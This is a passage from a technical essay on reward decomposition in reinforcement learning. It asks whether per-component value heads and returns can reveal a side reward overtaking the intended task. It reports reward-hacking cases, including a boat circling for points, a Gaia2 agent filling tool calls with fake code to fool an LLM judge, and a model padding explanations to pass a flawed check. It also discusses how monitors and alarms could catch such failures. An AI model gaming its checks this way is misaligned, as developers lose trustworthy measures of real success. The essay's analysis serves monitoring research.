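A low discount factor can prevent attractors. Laroche and colleagues prove that attractors can't occur when γ is at most 1 / (number of actions − 1), provided no reward is negative and the agent can undo every move. With four actions, the limit is one-third. They tested the problem in Pac-Boy, a maze with up to 75 fruits worth 1 each and two randomly moving ghosts that give a reward of −10 per touch. With γ = 0.9, the HRA-style agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With γ = 0.4, it played almost perfectly.

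But at γ = 0.4, a fruit ten steps away counts for about 0.0001, and slight noise in the rewards can hide it. An agent whose heads evaluated the joint policy also played almost perfectly, with γ = 0.9. It did better than the HRA-style agent even when the variance of its reward noise was 100 times as large. Random-policy heads did worse than both because they made the agent too cautious near ghosts, and it rarely ate all the fruit.

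Joint-policy heads lose one of HRA's advantages. Laroche and colleagues can guarantee that these heads lead to the best policy only if every head receives the full state, because a head that receives information about only one fruit can't predict where the agent will go next. In Pac-Boy, the method worked without this guarantee. A developer who wants trustworthy readings should still give every head the full state, even if learning takes longer.

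### HRA in Cliffworld and Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues compared the three rules in Cliffworld, their grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure. Only HRA's component values stayed far from the exact ones. Each step's reward had four components. A cliff gave a penalty of 10, gold gave a reward of 10, and the two treasures gave rewards of 1 and 15. Touching a cliff, the monster or a treasure ended the episode. The monster's penalty is 20 in the text but 2 in the map's caption, so repeating the experiment would require checking the code. The best policy avoids the monster either way.

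The researchers measured the average absolute error of the learned values for the agent's current policy without exploration. They also measured performance, averaging five training runs with ten test games at each point. The Sarsa and drQ agents learned the best policy, but the HRA agent did not.

The HRA agent reached the cell directly below the treasure, then kept moving right into a wall, which left it in the same cell until the episode ended. The values from the separate heads explain this behaviour. Moving up would collect the treasure and end the episode. After moving right, the agent could still get both the treasure and the gold in the cliffs. The treasure head therefore gave moving right nearly the same value as moving up, and the gold head added more for any move that kept the episode going. For a treasure worth 15 and the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, delaying by one step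 lowers the treasure's value by only 0.15, so even a small gold value would make this cell an attractor, where the agent stays instead of collecting the treasure.

HRA also failed in Lunar Lander, where its policy kept getting worse during training. The agent flew out of view or toppled over and crashed. Shortly before one crash, its RDX showed that it preferred doing nothing to firing the main engine because doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and tilt. In HRA, the crash head predicts the value of doing nothing as if every later action would be chosen to prevent a crash. Its prediction therefore leaves out the crash that the agent's real policy is about to cause, and the agent chooses based on the smaller penalties.

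Despite these failures, separate heads can still help a developer who trains with HRA. Juozapaitis and colleagues found the fault by asking why the gold values made no sense for the agent they were watching. But a developer who took HRA's task value as a forecast of the agent's task return would have thought the agent was promising.

### What drQ guarantees

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that drQ's component values converge, with probability 1, to the component values of the best joint policy. The theorem applies when the algorithm stores a separate number for every component, state and action. It also requires the usual conditions for Q-learning:

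- The agent must keep trying every action in every state, without limit.
- The learning rates must add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

The total value follows the ordinary Q-learning rule, so existing convergence proofs apply to it. Convergence is harder to prove for the components, because the joint policy's next action can change for reasons unrelated to a given component. Early in training, an update may therefore make that component's value less accurate. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that after a finite number of updates, the totals rank the best action first in every state. The joint policy then stops changing, and each head only has to evaluate a fixed policy.

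*Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2022) seems to contradict this. Fatemi and Tavakoli prove that the total converges for a broader family of algorithms that use the joint next action, but they write that a single component's value does not represent an expected return and has meaning only as part of the sum. This warning is fair early in training, when the policy keeps changing, but too strong for a settled policy, where the update is the standard way to estimate one component's return under that policy.

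Ties are an exception. When r is exactly at the crossing in collect-or-work, working gives a task value of 9.025 and no side value, while collecting forever gives a side value of 9.025 and no task value. Both policies are optimal, so the best total doesn't determine the components. Near the crossing, a small error in the totals can change the joint policy and eventually swap the two component values, although the total barely changes. A developer who sees two components swap values while the total stays steady has probably found a near-tie, which is worth investigating because a small change in a weight could determine which policy is optimal.

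The theorem doesn't cover neural networks. Juozapaitis and colleagues built a network version of drQ that worked in both of their environments, but MacGlashan and colleagues found large errors on Ant, so heads with the right update rule can still fail.

### Exploration in Sarsa's values

Sarsa's values include the effects of exploration because its target uses whatever action the agent takes next, even a random one. Suppose an agent walks ten cells along a cliff and picks one of four actions at random on 10% of its steps. If one of the four leads over the edge, the agent has a 2.5% chance of falling at each step and about a 22% chance over the whole walk. With a penalty of 10 for falling, the cliff head would predict roughly −2.2, even though the same agent never falls once the developer switches exploration off.

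Juozapaitis and colleagues prefer drQ for this reason. They point out that reducing exploration wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the heads need examples of other actions to predict those actions' values. Their results suggest the difference can be small, since Sarsa's values in Cliffworld were also almost exact for the policy without exploration.

A developer watching a training run may prefer Sarsa's values, because the agent is exploring during the run and its logged returns include the same accidents. Values from drQ are better for predicting how an agent will behave after training, if it stops exploring then.

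### Heads that lag behind the agent

Even with the right update rule, a head's estimates take time to adjust when the policy changes. For example, if a collect-or-work agent with r = 0.5 has always worked and then switches to collecting at every step, its task value for collecting should fall from 8.574 to zero. The target for each update is 0.95 times the current estimate, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate falls by only 0.5% per update and takes about 138 updates to halve. At γ = 0.99, halving would take about 693 updates.

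The logged task return drops to zero in the first complete episode after the switch, so once the agent has changed its behaviour, the change shows up in the log sooner than in the heads. A task value that stays high while the task return falls may just be out of date.

Networks add further delays. SAC-D calculates its targets from a copy of the critic that moves only 0.5% of the way toward the current critic at each training step. It also trains on a store of up to a million past steps. Each time it reuses a step, it draws the next action from the current policy, so the old data doesn't make the heads estimate an old policy's values, but the agent may no longer visit most of the stored states.

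When a side reward dominates, the task head also loses the data it needs. An agent that only collects produces no new examples of work, and the old examples eventually drop out of the store. The positive crash values that MacGlashan and colleagues saw in Lunar Lander may have a similar cause. They appeared after the agent had learned to land and were most pronounced when the researchers cut the store to 20,000 steps, which made old crashes drop out sooner.

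They corrected the crash head by capping its targets at zero and penalising positive predictions. This made the values easier to interpret but didn't change how well the agent learned. The correction also removes a useful warning, because a head that can't go above zero will have the right sign even when its predictions are poor.

### Comparing predictions with returns

A developer can test for all these problems by comparing each head's predictions with the rewards the agent then collects. The program records each component's rewards during an episode. When the episode ends, it works backwards to calculate each component's discounted return from every step. Plotting these returns beside the predictions shows where a head is wrong. For the HRA agent at r = 0.4, the task head predicts 8.574 at every step, but the measured return is zero.

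MacGlashan and colleagues found the delayed landing reward in Lunar Lander this way. Most of their trained agent's predictions matched the measured returns well. Near the end of each episode, all the predictions became flat. This was correct for most components, because the agent had little left to collect, but the measured landing return kept rising. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 100 is worth about 79 when it is 24 steps away and 100 when it arrives. The agent's observations don't change during the wait, so the landing head can only predict the same value throughout.

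Even the best single number would typically be off by about 6 points over those 25 steps, and more training could not have removed this error. MacGlashan and colleagues measured an error close to this before they added an observation of how long the lander had been motionless. They tested the new value model on 200 successful landings that they had not used to train it.

The comparison is fair only if the returns come from the policy that the heads describe. MacGlashan and colleagues evaluated their agents without random actions, but recorded the landing-test episodes with exploration on, as SAC-D's values require. For drQ, a developer should switch exploration off. A random-policy head would need returns from an agent that moves at random, so comparing its predictions with the real agent's returns would reflect both the head's error and the difference between the two policies.

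Time limits can also distort the measured return. If the program cuts off an endless episode after 100 steps, the measurement misses only 0.6% of the discounted return from the start for an agent that collects forever with γ = 0.95. At γ = 0.99 it misses 37%, and the side head's predictions will seem far too high even if they are exact. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their recorded episodes ended at a time limit, which may have made the training targets inaccurate. A developer can reduce the problem by comparing only states that are far enough from the cutoff.

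Ordinary episodes also test only the actions that the agent takes. If the agent always chooses to work, its returns can confirm only the value of working, not the value of collecting, which would reveal an approaching switch. The developer can test the value of collecting with the repeated runs from a chosen state that *TABX* describes, by forcing the agent to collect once and then letting it follow its usual policy. At r = 0.44, an agent that normally works should then receive a side return of 0.44 and a discounted task return of about 8.57. If the heads predict something very different, their estimate of how close the agent is to switching is also unreliable.

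## Can the listed components show that the intended task has lost?

Even if every value head is exact and describes the policy the agent actually follows, a sceptic can object that the heads, like the log, cover only the components the designer wrote down. The reward may have no component for the task, or it may have one that the agent can collect without doing the task. The designer could also have divided the same reward into different components, which would change the readings. The readings also don't measure how well the agent would have done at the task without the side reward.

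### A task with no component of its own

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to circle in an isolated lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

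The game score was the only reward component in this case, so its share was 100% from the first episode and would also have been 100% for an agent that won every race. An accurate value head would have predicted a high score for the circling boat.

OpenAI mentions no separate reward for racing that a developer could have watched fall. The team had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. DeepMind (2020) makes it sound as if there was a separate racing reward, because it calls the points a shaping reward that changed the best policy. Calling the points a side reward doesn't help a developer, because the side reward's share of the total would still be 100% whether a boat races or circles.

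Training without a task component is normal in some fields. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) studied 29 simulated robot tasks in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*. For each task, they distinguished a task reward, such as distance travelled or reaching a goal, from a heuristic reward made up of terms that guide the robot. The standard training set-up for one of their two benchmarks uses only the heuristic reward. Agents trained this way generally did better at the tasks than agents trained on the task reward alone. Training can therefore succeed without a task component, but the listed components can't then show whether it has.

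A developer can fix this by measuring the outcome without training on it. For the boat, the measure could be the fraction of the course it completes. The developer can add this measure to the reward as a component with a weight of zero, which leaves the total reward unchanged. The measure then has its own return and can have its own value head. If the boat circled, its score would climb while its course progress stayed low. The influence metric wouldn't show this, because a component with zero weight has zero influence by definition.

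A partial measure like course progress is more informative than a record of finished races, because an untrained agent finishes none. People can also watch some episodes and notice failures that nobody thought to measure, but this works only if they can recognise success. OpenAI suggests that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles.

### A success check that the agent can fool

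A reward with a task component can fail too, if the agent learns to collect that component without doing the task. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for language-model agents, documents such a case. Its developers trained an agent using the benchmark's verifier, a program that judges whether the agent has completed a task, as the reward. In the search tasks, the verifier expected only one write action, a tool call that changes something. The agent learned to fill such calls with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. These overwhelmed the language model that judged part of the result, so it passed answers that should have failed. The developers stopped this by adding a general style check.

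A developer watching the components would have seen the task return rise. The task share would also have looked normal, because no side reward caused the failure.

*Gaia2* doesn't report how far the verifier's scores drifted from real success. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) measured this kind of drift in a setting where the true reward could be calculated exactly. A program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, and a language model has to name the features that explain the decision. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so the researchers could work out which sets of features are enough to determine each decision.

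The true reward combines precision, the fraction of the named features that matter, with recall, the fraction of the necessary features that the model names:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers also trained models on flawed checks. One of these, the sufficiency check, tests only whether the named features are enough to settle the decision. Suppose three features are enough. A model that names only those three gets full marks on the check and a true reward of 1. If it names eight features, including those three, it still gets full marks, but its precision drops to 3/8, which lowers its true reward to about 0.55.

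All the models started with a true reward of 0.731 and trained for 150 steps. The true reward also included small penalties for long answers and wrong decisions.

| Reward used in training | Final score on that reward | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Sufficiency check | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Recall only | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Correct decision only | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The model trained on the sufficiency check scored higher than the one trained on the true reward, but it had become worse at the task. It had learned to pad its explanations, which named an average of 7.5 and 8.6 features by the end of its two training runs. Their word counts were not unusual, so the padding would have been visible in a count of named features but not in a log of answer length.

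The model trained only on correct decisions got full marks on nearly every answer, so 137 of the 150 training steps gave it nothing to learn from.

Training on the sufficiency check also produced a lower true reward than training on the true reward itself in all ten replication runs. The difference varied in size and exceeded two standard errors in seven runs. The models were small and explained only one kind of decision. A language-model judge, though also imperfect, did about as well as the exact reward, so a developer can't assume that an agent will exploit every error in a check.

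### Checking the check

The best protection is a second evaluation that isn't used in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the verifier used in training with a panel of reference verifiers on medical and science questions. The weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 76–82% of judgments, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%. The model trained with the weaker verifier peaked at step 200, while the model trained with the stronger one was still improving at the last checkpoint. Even with the stronger verifier, the panel rejected some of the newly credited answers throughout training.

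Robotics has less evidence of this kind. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of the verifiers that judge whether robots succeed, researchers have barely studied how far a robot can be trained against a learned verifier before the score stops tracking the task. Claims that a verifier resists exploitation come from its own developers. The survey suggests scoring the trained robot with both the verifier used in training and a panel of held-out verifiers, since a robot that has really improved should pass both.

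Developers can also look for flaws before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, which means feeding it many generated inputs to find any it wrongly accepts. For example, a code verifier that accepts printed output as proof of correctness may reward a program that doesn't implement the requested function.

Arunkumar and colleagues gave each check pairs of explanations with known true rewards and measured how often it scored the worse one higher, counting each tie as half an error. The error rate was 20.8% for the sufficiency check and 50.4% for the check on decisions alone, which is no better than chance. Combined with a short pilot run, this test predicted which kind of failure each check would cause. The test requires examples with known true rewards, which are hard to get for many tasks.

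A second check may share the weaknesses of the first, and it stops being independent once the developer trains on it. After the *Gaia2* developers added the style check to their verifier, the agent was also learning to satisfy that check, so they would need another measure to detect the next exploit.

### The same reward, divided differently

An agent learns from the total reward, but each component's value depends on how the designer divides that total. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) notes that any environment's reward has an "endless array of different decompositions", many of which reveal nothing new.

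In the collect-or-work example with r = 0.5, the agent collects forever for a value of 10 and gives up a task worth 9.025. Suppose the designer decides that part of the 0.5 is "progress" and counts it as task reward.

| Progress per step | Side reward per step | Task value of collecting | Side value of collecting | Side share | Best plan without the side reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 100% | Work |
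| 0.3 | 0.2 | 6 | 4 | 40% | Work |
| 0.46 | 0.04 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 8% | Collect |

The total reward and the agent's behaviour are the same in every row, but the side share falls from 100% to 8%. In the last row, even removing the side reward doesn't reveal the problem, because the progress reward alone is enough to keep the agent collecting. An influence reading would therefore not identify the side reward as a cause.

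The designer could also split the 0.5 into a positive and a negative part, so that collecting gives +5 for progress and −4.5 as a side penalty. The component values would then be 100 and −90, and an agent that never works would have a task share of 53%.

Some rewards are split for purely technical reasons. Fatemi and Tavakoli describe an algorithm that takes the logarithm of its values, and logarithms work only for positive numbers. The algorithm therefore puts positive rewards in one component and the sizes of negative rewards in another, then subtracts the second from the first to recover the original reward. The components' shares would show how much of the reward was positive, but not whether the reward came from the task.

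A component's name can also be wrong by accident. Lee and colleagues asked twelve graduate students to write reward functions for a robot arm that had to open a cabinet. Two of the final functions had the wrong sign on the distance term, so they rewarded the robot for moving away from the cabinet. A developer who saw a large return labelled "distance" might have thought the robot was getting closer.

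The split is less arbitrary than this objection implies, because MacGlashan and colleagues used components that the environments' programs already added together. They didn't choose the split to produce a particular reading. But programmers may have written those terms separately for convenience.

*Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* offers two tests for a useful split: an agent should be able to obtain each component without the others, and no component should be trivial. The relabelled "progress" fails the first test because the agent earns it only by collecting, which also earns the side reward. But a component can pass both tests without being part of the task. For example, a reward for hitting targets and a reward for finishing a race could both pass, regardless of which one the designer called the task.

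A developer should therefore define the task component before training, tie it to a result that matters, and keep the definition fixed. The success rate is also a check that doesn't depend on the split, because the agent never finishes the task in any of the table's three rows.

### What the agent would achieve without the side reward

A low task return may mean that the side reward is drawing the agent away from the task, or that the task is too hard for the agent to learn. Component values can't show which explanation is right because they describe only the current policy. The direct test is to train another agent on the task reward alone and compare task returns.

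Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, built this comparison into training. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), is for agents that receive an exploration bonus. Let J_task(π) be the expected discounted task return of policy π, and J_total(π) its expected discounted return including the bonus. The aim is to

maximise J_total(π), subject to J_task(π) = max over π′ of J_task(π′)

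The constraint requires the agent to earn as much task reward as the best possible agent, so exploration can only affect the choice among policies that are equally good at the task. Nobody knows the best possible return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses that policy's return in its place.

The joint policy learns from the reward

(1 + α) × task reward + exploration bonus

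where α is a weight that changes during training. After each round of updates to the joint policy, the algorithm sets

α ← α − β[J_task(joint) − J_task(task-only)]

where β is a small step size. If the joint policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, the bracket is negative and α goes up. Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.1 and the joint policy is behind by 2. Then α rises to 0.7, and the weight on the task reward rises from 1.5 to 1.7. If the joint policy is ahead, α falls and exploration counts for relatively more.

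α is therefore useful to monitor, since whether it rises or falls shows which policy the algorithm currently estimates to be better at the task. A rising α is a warning that the bonus may be reducing task reward, but it doesn't mean the agent is getting worse.

Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO on a small map where the agent received a reward of 1 for every step it spent at a goal at the top. Dots appeared along a corridor at the bottom, in new random positions each episode, so they kept producing an exploration bonus from random network distillation (RND). The dots distracted an agent trained on the plain sum of rewards, and it did worse than a task-only agent. EIPO did better than both. Its α fell for about the first 500,000 steps, levelled off as the agent found the goal, and rose after about a million steps while the task return was improving.

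### Results on Atari games

The main experiment covered 61 Atari games, with at least five training runs per method and game. Chen and colleagues calculated the probability that a run of one method would beat a run of another on the same game. Ordinary RND beat task-only training with a probability of 0.49, so adding the bonus was about as likely to hurt as to help. EIPO beat task-only training with a probability of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67), and it beat a version that steadily reduced the bonus with a probability of 0.59.

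The average scores on individual games show what the comparison adds:

| Game | Task only | RND | RND with rescaled task reward | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,485 |
| Elevator Action | 45,704 | 9,778 | 12,121 | 48,303 |
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 15,352 |
| Crazy Climber | 151,203 | 147,677 | 135,970 | 137,036 |

On Elevator Action, the task-only agent scored nearly five times as much as the RND agent, which scored 9,778 points. A developer who saw only the RND agent's score might have thought that agent was doing well. On Montezuma's Revenge, the task-only agent scored almost nothing, so removing the bonus would have been a mistake.

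In James Bond, rescaling the task reward was enough to recover the loss, so the problem was mostly the relative scale of the two rewards rather than exploration itself. EIPO was built on the rescaled version, so its lead over ordinary RND on this game is weak evidence that the constraint helped.

EIPO doesn't guarantee that the constraint holds. Its average scores on Crazy Climber, Asterix and Amidar were 9% to 14% lower than those from task-only training, although Chen and colleagues describe it as matching or beating task-only training on every game. Some of this gap may be noise. EIPO also can't turn the bonus off completely, because the bonus keeps a weight of 1 however large α becomes. The researchers attributed a poor result on the racing game Enduro, with a different bonus, to this. EIPO's gains with that bonus were generally less consistent.

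### When the task-only agent is a poor reference

An agent can match a task-only agent and still perform far below what it could achieve, because the task-only agent may have learned very little. Lee and colleagues found this on their robot tasks, where EIPO did better than task-only training but no better than training on the heuristic reward alone.

They proposed Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO), which instead requires the agent to earn at least as much task reward as an agent trained only on the heuristic reward. HEPO adapts α in much the same way. A HEPO run had a 62% chance of beating a heuristic-only run. With the rewards written by the twelve students, HEPO did significantly better than heuristic-only training in nine cases.

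If resources allow, comparing the joint agent with both reference agents is more informative than using only one, because each comparison detects a different problem. If the task-only agent earns more task reward than the joint agent, the side reward is reducing task performance. If the agent trained only on the side reward behaves just like the joint agent, the task reward is having no visible effect, which is close to the definition of dominance.

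*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) goes further by keeping the side reward out of the base policy's objective. It trains several exploratory policies on different bonuses, then uses the task reward to calculate the base policy's update. The bonuses can still send exploration in an unhelpful direction.

### The cost of a second agent

A fully separate task-only run roughly doubles the cost of training. One run may not be enough, because results vary with the random seed.

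EIPO and HEPO each train two policies but need less data because the policies share it. In EIPO, the policies take turns playing, and each learns from the other's games. They also share most of their network to save memory. In HEPO, each policy collects half the episodes and both learn from all of them, so the method needs no more data than ordinary PPO. When Lee and colleagues made HEPO's policies take turns instead, performance dropped. They also warn that keeping two policies in memory may be impractical for large language models.

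Because the two policies in EIPO share data, the task-only policy can learn from rooms that the exploring policy discovered, whereas a separate task-only agent would have to find them itself. The gap between the two EIPO policies therefore measures how much the bonus hurts task performance when both learn from the same experience, but not how much it helped them get that experience. Measuring both effects requires a separate task-only run.

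A test that takes less compute is to copy the current agent, set the side weight to zero and continue training the copy for a short time. If its task return rises quickly, the side reward was probably limiting it. If it doesn't rise, the result is unclear, because an agent that has stopped trying other actions may keep its old behavior even after the side reward is removed.

All these comparisons also depend on the task reward being correct. In the last row of the relabelled collect-or-work example, a task-only agent would also collect forever, so the comparison would show no loss from the side reward. An agent trained only on a faulty success check could learn to exploit it just as well as the original agent did.

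### Which failures the components can reveal

Component returns and values depend on an agent's behaviour only through the rewards it receives. If every component gives the same reward at every step whether the agent does the task or fakes it, the readings will be identical, however accurate the value heads are. Component monitoring can therefore detect a failure only if at least one component gives a different reward when the agent does not do the task.

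| Failure | What the components show | What can reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| A side reward displaces a task reward that only success can earn | Task return falls or stays near zero | The components, with a task-only run to rule out a task that is too hard |
| A side reward reduces the task return but doesn't eliminate it | Task return may look normal | A task-only run |
| The reward has no task component | Returns rise | An outcome measure kept out of training |
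| The agent fools the success check | Task return rises | An independent check |
| The designer counts a side reward as task reward | Task share is high | An outcome measure that doesn't depend on the split |

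## Can people and automatic rules act on the readings?

Even when a failure changes a component's value, a person or program still has to notice the change and respond. Researchers have tested whether people can use component values to understand already trained agents, and have built methods that adjust or ignore components automatically. Nobody appears to have measured how reliably people or programs would detect a side reward becoming dominant during training.

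### Reward bars in a strategy game

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. They watched an agent in a simple strategy game choose which of four objects to attack. One group saw reward bars, which showed the agent's Q-value for each action, with a separate bar for each of six reward components. A second group saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game map that most affect those values. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

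At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target before seeing its choice and any explanation. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Across all four groups, reward bars were associated with better descriptions (p = 0.012), while the evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

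No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. In one decision that depended on the agent's own health, everyone who saw only reward bars predicted the wrong target. In three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. A training dashboard that plots returns, values and influence for nine components could overwhelm its users in the same way.

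The agent also had a fault similar to those a developer would look for. Its values predicted large penalties for damaging friendly forts, even for many actions that attacked enemies. This happened because the agent had learned with Sarsa, so its values included the effects of random attacks it made while exploring. Eight of the roughly 60 participants who saw reward bars pointed out the fault without being asked to look for one, and none of the other participants did.

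### Ranking what an agent values

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) gave participants a task closer to detecting dominance. For each pair of reward components, participants said which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent. After screening, 127 people judged four driving agents, which earned different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-most lane. Another 159 judged three Pac-Man agents.

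Some participants saw short videos, and others saw still images with reward bars. The researchers chose which situations to show either at random or with HIGHLIGHTS, which picks states where the choice of action matters most. Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both environments with both selection methods. HIGHLIGHTS made a significant overall difference only in Pac-Man, and only among people who saw videos.

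Close calls remained hard. One driving agent earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and participants identified its preference this often:

| What participants saw | Correct |
|---|---|
| Videos of random situations | 18% |
| Videos chosen by HIGHLIGHTS | 26% |
| Reward bars for random situations | 44% |
| Reward bars for situations chosen by HIGHLIGHTS | 55% |

With three possible answers, guessing would be right a third of the time. Even the best group was right just over half the time (95% confidence interval 41% to 69%). This matters for monitoring because a gradual takeover passes through a stage where the two rewards are nearly tied.

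The study may overstate how much reward bars help. The researchers looked at the Pac-Man agents' Q-values as well as their actions to decide what the agents preferred, so people with reward bars saw some of the evidence used to set the correct answers. The heads also used HRA's update rule, so the bars might not match what the real agent would collect.

### From finished agents to training runs

In both studies, participants examined a finished agent and answered a question that told them what to look for. A developer watches an agent change over hours or days and has to decide whether anything is wrong. Neither experiment showed participants a component growing relative to the others over time, so neither measured how soon a person would notice. On the other hand, the participants were mostly laypeople, and an engineer who wrote the reward would know which component was meant to reward the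 task.

Later studies haven't closed this gap. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to work out which of four goals a Pac-Man agent was pursuing. One explanation described the total reward the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps, without dividing it into components. People who saw it were right 34.9% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Most of the advantage over guessing came from an agent that earned negative rewards for staying alive, which people identified 50.5% of the time from the sign of the rewards alone. For the other three goals, accuracy averaged about 30%.

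People did better with videos of the agent in similar situations, getting 53.0% of answers right. With the reward descriptions, they were right in 36.9% of the answers they felt confident about and 30.6% of those they felt unconfident about, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. A developer should therefore watch some episodes before acting on a reading that seems clear.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used language models to divide a reward program into components and explain the component Q-values in words. The system matched users' questions to the right explanation tool with 96.7% accuracy, but that figure doesn't measure whether people understood the answers.

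### Letting a language model reweight the components

Automatic methods don't rely on a person to watch the readings. In *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2025) changed the weights of reward components while simulated robots were training. Their method, AHRS, gives the value network one head per component and calculates a separate advantage Aᵢ for each. PPO then updates the policy using the weighted sum Σᵢ wᵢAᵢ.

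Before training, a language model writes one extra reward component and a set of formulas that turn the mean and variance of each component's return into a weight. Every 100 rounds of training, GPT-4o receives the task description, the environment's code and the components' current and recent returns, and picks one of the formulas. Each component's weight is then 0.5 plus the formula's result.

Huang and colleagues tested AHRS on six robot tasks and reported an average gain of 6.48% in accumulated reward over ordinary PPO. The table compares AHRS with simpler versions of it. Where the paper doesn't give an average, the table uses one calculated from the results for each task.

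| Method | Average change from PPO |
|---|---|
| AHRS | +6.5% |
| AHRS without the extra reward | +4.3% |
| PPO with the extra reward | +2.3% |
| AHRS with randomly chosen formulas | −1.6% |
| Weights set directly by the language model | −1.9% |

The choice of formula therefore seems to matter. But the score is total reward, so a higher score could come from side rewards as well as from the task.

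Several of the formulas would also be dangerous as protection against dominance, because they give more weight to components that already have higher returns. The simplest sets the calculated weight to the component's share of the total return. In collect-or-work at r = 0.5, an agent that collects half the time has a side share of about 5%. The weights become 0.55 for the side reward and 1.45 for the task, which has the same effect as cutting r to 0.19, so training would push the agent to work. Once the agent collects 99% of the time, the side share is 83% and the weights become 1.33 and 0.67. This is like raising r to 1.0, more than twice the crossing point of 0.451.

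Huang and colleagues designed the formulas to speed up learning, so this isn't a failure by their standard. A safeguard would have to treat the task reward differently from the other components, as EIPO does when it raises the task weight after the joint policy falls behind.

### Ignoring a component when the agent chooses

A developer may also be able to change a trained agent's behaviour without retraining it. Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, train one head per component and choose the action with the highest value of

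Σᵢ mᵢQᵢ(s, a)

where mᵢ is the component's mask. A mask of 1 includes the component, 0 hides it, and a negative mask turns it into a penalty. During training, every head uses the next action of the masked policy. A hidden component still gets a head, which learns how much of that component an agent would collect while ignoring it.

The researchers tested the method in Coup, a card game where players can lie about which cards they hold. Winning gave a reward of 10, while a successful lie, a successful challenge and baiting an opponent into a false challenge each gave 1. They trained an agent with every reward component except winning hidden, then varied the mask on lying from −5 to 5 and simulated 5,000 games at each setting.

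Higher masks produced more lying and fewer wins. With a mask of 1, lies made up as much as 70% of the agent's actions. Negative masks brought lying close to zero with little effect on the win rate. The pattern was similar against opponents chosen to be difficult for each version of the agent.

In collect-or-work at r = 0.5, hiding the side reward would make an agent that always collects switch immediately to working, provided the task head still estimates the value of working accurately.

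Keane and colleagues themselves chose which component to hide, so their results don't show that a program could have detected the problem. Lying is also unusually easy to define in Coup. The method needs a Q-value for each action, so it doesn't work for most language models trained by comparing groups of answers.

### What an alarm needs

An automatic alarm would need a baseline from at least one healthy run, meaning one in which the agent learned the task properly. Without it, a developer can't tell whether a 40% share for the side reward is unusual. The alarm would also need a threshold for the side reward's share or influence, set above what healthy runs reach, and a minimum duration so that one noisy batch doesn't set it off. It must also confirm that task success has fallen, or has stalled at a stage when healthy runs were improving.

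The success measure can itself be wrong. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming tasks, found that held-out tests sometimes failed honest attempts and passed programs that hadn't solved the problem.

Suppose a collect-or-work agent has learned to work at r = 0.4, and the developer gradually raises r to 0.5. In the baseline runs at r = 0.4, the side share never exceeded 4% and the agent eventually succeeded every time. The developer checks the log at regular intervals and sets the alarm to go off when the side share has been above 25% for three checks in a row and success is at least 5 percentage points below the baseline.

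The table uses assumed values for how often the agent collects at each check (p), with episodes limited to 100 steps. The last column gives the total value of collecting minus that of working, which is (r − 0.45125) / (1 − 0.95p).

| Check | r | p | Side share | Success rate | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 100% | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 100% | −0.01 |
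| 3 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.5% | 100% | +0.01 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 5% | 100% | +0.05 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 31% | 100% | +0.34 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 49% | 99% | +0.50 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 71% | 86% | +0.71 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 83% | 63% | +0.82 |

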